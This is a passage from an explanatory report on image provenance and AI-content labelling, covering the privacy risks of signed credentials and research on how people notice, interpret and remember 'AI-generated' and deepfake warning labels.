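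Leaving out names wouldn't remove the risk entirely. Someone who collects an activist's published photographs could use their times, places and device identifiers to work out where she has been. A government could also require journalists to register before their work can carry a valid credential, without any change to the C2PA specification. Checking a file can also leave a record of the viewer. Google's detector, for example, deletes uploads after giving a result but keeps a signature of each one for 24 hours.

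WITNESS generally supports transparency rules but objects to systems that unnecessarily tie a picture to a person. Apple's design shows that proof of capture doesn't require a public identity. All Reference Images carry the same Apple signature, so an outside observer can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. Gregory, who has worked on these problems for WITNESS, praises this. But the design relies more heavily on one company, and InfoQ reports that developers questioned an anonymity guarantee that depends on Apple's own cloud.

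Photographers who decline to sign their work risk having real pictures rejected as synthetic, and the risk grows as signing becomes more common. Suppose 95% of real photographs carried credentials, and a viewer saw 1,000 pictures, 100 of them synthetic and unsigned. A viewer who rejected all 145 unsigned pictures would reject 45 real ones, some taken with old cameras and others by people who had good reason to avoid leaving a record.

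## Do people notice, understand and remember labels about origin?

When a platform finds a watermark or signed record in a file, it still has to tell users, usually with a short label such as "AI-generated". The label helps viewers only if they notice it, understand it, let it change what they believe and remember it later. Experiments have found problems at each of these steps.

### Noticing the label

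Many synthetic items have no label for people to notice. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, identified 220 campaign videos for the 2026 US midterms that were made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of them contained no disclosure. The true share could be higher, because researchers are more likely to miss an AI video if nothing in it mentions AI. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, but one advertisement showed the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech that he never gave. State laws have not solved the problem, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026).

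People can also miss a label. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, usually with a small banner label below it. Some said afterwards that they had not noticed the banner at first. People scrolling through a feed would probably miss more labels, because these participants had only one post to look at.

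Very few people click on a provenance label to find out what it means. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues had 202 people choose and read news articles, some with provenance labels under the pictures. Clicking on a label opened an explanation, but the click rate was only 2% to 6%, depending on the label's design. This is a problem for Content Credentials, because C2PA recommends showing the provenance record in four levels of detail, starting with a small sign that a record exists and whether it is valid. If people click as rarely elsewhere, most will never see more than that sign.

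### What people think a label means

Forstner and colleagues tested a simplified C2PA label and a letter grade modelled on European food labels. Of the people who saw a label, 44% thought it showed how trustworthy the article was, although it was only about the picture. The labels raised trust in the articles but had no significant effect on trust in the pictures.

Confusion may be greater than these results suggest, because the researchers also accepted "how trustworthy the image is" and "how much of the picture is real/fake" as correct answers. A signed record shows neither directly. People who saw the C2PA label also often overestimated how well they understood it.

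The wording of a label also affects how people understand it. Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process labels, which describe how an image was made, from harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. Their participants found "AI-generated" much more helpful than "misleading" for understanding how the image was made. They also said "AI-generated" helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although that label describes only how the image was made. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), earlier research found that people understood "AI generated" correctly but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them.

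People can also read too much into "AI-generated". *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested the label on headlines with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants assumed the label meant that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false.

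Explaining the reason for using AI may soften this reaction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to a generated news image when the outlet said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used AI to save money. Generated images still lowered trust in the outlet compared with photographs.

### How much labels change belief

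In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that called the image both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. These effects are modest. After a drop of 0.14, someone who started in the middle of the group would believe the claim less strongly than about 56% of people who saw no label. After a drop of 0.34, the figure would be about 63%.

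The label "AI-generated" had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI made people less likely to say they would share or like it. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a misleading image therefore has reason to label it as misleading.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so believing less was always the right response. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which tested 11,044 people, included true posts, and labels lowered belief in those too. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* found the same in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the US and EU. In the terms used for the Nepal clips, the label concerns the file question, but people use it to answer the event question. Labeling a generated picture of a real flood could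 therefore lead people to doubt that the flood happened.

The Debrief reports on an experiment with just over 400 participants in which an AI label on short science posts made accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. The experiment used only text, and its result for false posts conflicts with those of most other experiments, so it needs repeating.

Labels seem to matter less when AI writes an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI wrote the message, some were told that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. According to Hedrih's *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (2026), the messages changed people's views by almost 10 percentage points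 on average, and the label made no significant difference, although most people believed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly found that an AI label made text seem less accurate but didn't significantly change support for the policy described in the text.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, because an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. But a picture of a flood is evidence of the flood only if it came from the scene, so these results don't show that labels on images are useless.

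### What a missing label suggests

In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. They called this the implied truth effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings in their first experiment lowered belief in the marked headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in the unmarked ones by 0.011. Treating a missing warning as a sign of truth is reasonable if most false items get a warning, but misleading otherwise.

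*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users saw six real photographs and six AI-generated or AI-altered images, and were asked whether the events shown had happened. One group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, chosen at random, and a third saw "misleading" instead. The two labels worked about equally well.

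| Kind of image | Change in belief that the event happened, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| AI image with a label | −0.09 |
| AI image without a label | +0.011 (not significant) |
| Real photograph | +0.024 |

On balance, the labels in this experiment helped people tell the AI images from the photographs. Average belief in the six AI images fell by about 0.04, and belief in the photographs rose.

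If the effects in the table stayed the same, labelling would raise average belief in AI images only when fewer than about one in nine had a label. With the average effect on all unlabelled images (0.019), the limit would be about one in six. The campaign videos were probably above both limits, since almost 30% disclosed their use of AI. The share could easily be lower among fakes meant to deceive. These limits are rough, because people who rarely saw labels might also draw weaker conclusions from a missing one.

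*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some AI content made the rest seem more authentic. The effect can extend to content that AI labels would never cover. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. They could also make people more likely to believe a false new caption on old flood footage.

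These findings seem to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' experiment, in which people who had watched disclosed AI videos doubted the human-made ones they saw later. This may be because Wolf's participants saw only AI videos at first, while Pawelczyk and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled images, so people could use the labels to sort them.

### Showing people a provenance record

A provenance record can include more than whether a picture is synthetic. In an early test, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues had 595 people in the US and UK rate posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with information based on the C2PA standard. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues report in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* that the information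 helped participants recognise deceptive content but also lowered their trust in some credible sources. Because everyone rated the feed in the same order, some of the change could also come from seeing the posts a second time.

Trattner and colleagues ran a much larger test in late 2024, with 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Participants saw news previews from outlets such as the BBC and The Sun. The space under the picture was blank or showed a Content Credentials logo, a few details such as the photographer and date, or a full record with a list of edits. Provenance information made the pictures seem more credible and raised trust in the outlets.

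The experiment shows that a record reassures people, but it didn't test whether a record helps them catch fakes, because all the pictures were genuine stock or news photographs. The researchers had to invent some of the details and used placeholder text for the edits. Participants couldn't check these, and a faker who imitated the display might gain trust in the same way. A platform can prevent this by showing the logo only after its own software has checked the signature, and by placing the logo outside the picture, where a faker can't draw one.

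### Knowing that a video is fake and still using it

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports experiments on the effects of warnings that viewers could hardly miss. In the first two experiments, Americans watched a video in which a fictional official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Each video had a real version with an actor and a deepfake version. Before watching, some people read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

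The table shows how many people in the second and third experiments thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Warning | Bribe, deepfake | Bribe, real video | Eating meat, deepfake | Eating meat, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| General | 63% | 82% | – | – |
| About this video | 47% | 66% | 56% | 79% |

In a comparison group, slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words in the bribe video, and only 10% judged Carter guilty because of the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half the deepfake's influence. It also weakened the real confession, so a wrong label can help a guilty person.

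Some people didn't believe the warning, but that can't explain all of the video's remaining influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, yet 28 of those 52 still used the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, 15 of 30 did the same.

These people identified the video as a deepfake minutes after watching it, so they had not forgotten where it came from. Source monitoring can explain why someone loses track of a video's origin, but not why someone who knows the origin still treats the video as evidence.

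Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* that a correction can leave a gap in a person's understanding of an event. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a politician as the driver. Warned participants blamed him less than unwarned ones did, but more than people who never saw the video. Even a warning combined with information about the witness's fraud convictions reduced the video's effect by only about half. Participants had no other suspect, which may be why the video still influenced them.

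The gap explanation fits the bribe less well, because only the video gives people a reason to think anyone took one. Researchers could test the explanation by telling some participants who the real driver was. If those participants then stopped blaming the politician, the lack of another suspect was probably the reason for the blame.

Another possible explanation is that participants treated Carter as a fictional character, since he existed only in the experiment. People readily say that a film character is guilty of murder, although they know the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of such thinking in people's written reasons but can't rule it out. Spearing and colleagues' warning also said only that the content was "likely to be false", so participants could accept the warning and still think the content might be true.

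A fake can also do damage without anyone treating it as evidence. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and that fact-checks did not fully undo the harm. The Reddit user who wanted a compromising video of the Chechen leader expected a similar effect.

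Warnings may also become less convincing as fakes improve. Among the people who accepted the specific warning in the third experiment, 80% cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, as a reason for thinking it was fake, while only 20% mentioned the warning. If a video has no visible defects, some people may believe it despite the warning.

### Remembering the label

There is less evidence on whether people remember labels. Adena and colleagues showed people a news article with a picture, then asked where the picture had come from. People remembered this poorly, and a label on the AI image did little to correct their mistakes. But they may never have noticed the label, so this result doesn't show that they forgot it.

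Wittenberg and colleagues gave people another task between seeing the post and rating its claims, and the labels still lowered belief. But that delay was short, and neither experiment tested people days or weeks later. It is still unclear whether people forget a label faster than the picture it came with, as source monitoring theory predicts.

A better test would first check that people had noticed the label, then ask them a week later about both the label and the event. Showing the label again should help if only people who had forgotten it now believed the event had happened, but it wouldn't be enough if people who remembered the label also believed the event had happened.

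### Designing better labels

It is fairly clear from the evidence that the label itself has to give the most important information, since few people click for an explanation. It also has to make clear what it applies to. "AI made this picture" leaves less room for confusion than a logo below a headline. If the claim is also false, the label should state that separately, so that people don't have to guess it from the word "AI". Covering the picture until the viewer taps on it would make the label harder to miss, but also more of a nuisance.

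Clark and Lewandowsky's results show that even a warning before the video is only partly effective. Adding a correction afterwards may help. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment with a misleading AI-written article, in which a general warning about AI errors had no effect on its own but made a later correction work better, and the two together eliminated the article's influence. Whether this also works for video needs testing. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that regulators consider removing or banning the most harmful deepfakes, since people can't be influenced by a video they never see.

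A label also has to stay with the content when people share it. The San Francisco flood video had an AI label on its original TikTok post, but a label that is part of the app is lost when someone saves the video and posts it elsewhere. The next platform could restore the label from a watermark or signed record, if either is still intact and the platform checks for it. Seeing the label again with each copy might also help people remember it.

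Platforms could also label files whose origin they don't know, instead of leaving them unlabeled. When Pennycook and colleagues added a "verified" label to some of the headlines that had passed a check, the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because people no longer took a missing label to mean that someone had checked the headline. An "origin unknown" label might do the same for pictures, though none of these experiments tested one. It would have to appear on most of what people see today, and people may learn to ignore a label they see that often. A platform could start by showing it only on posts about breaking news, or when someone is about to share a file.
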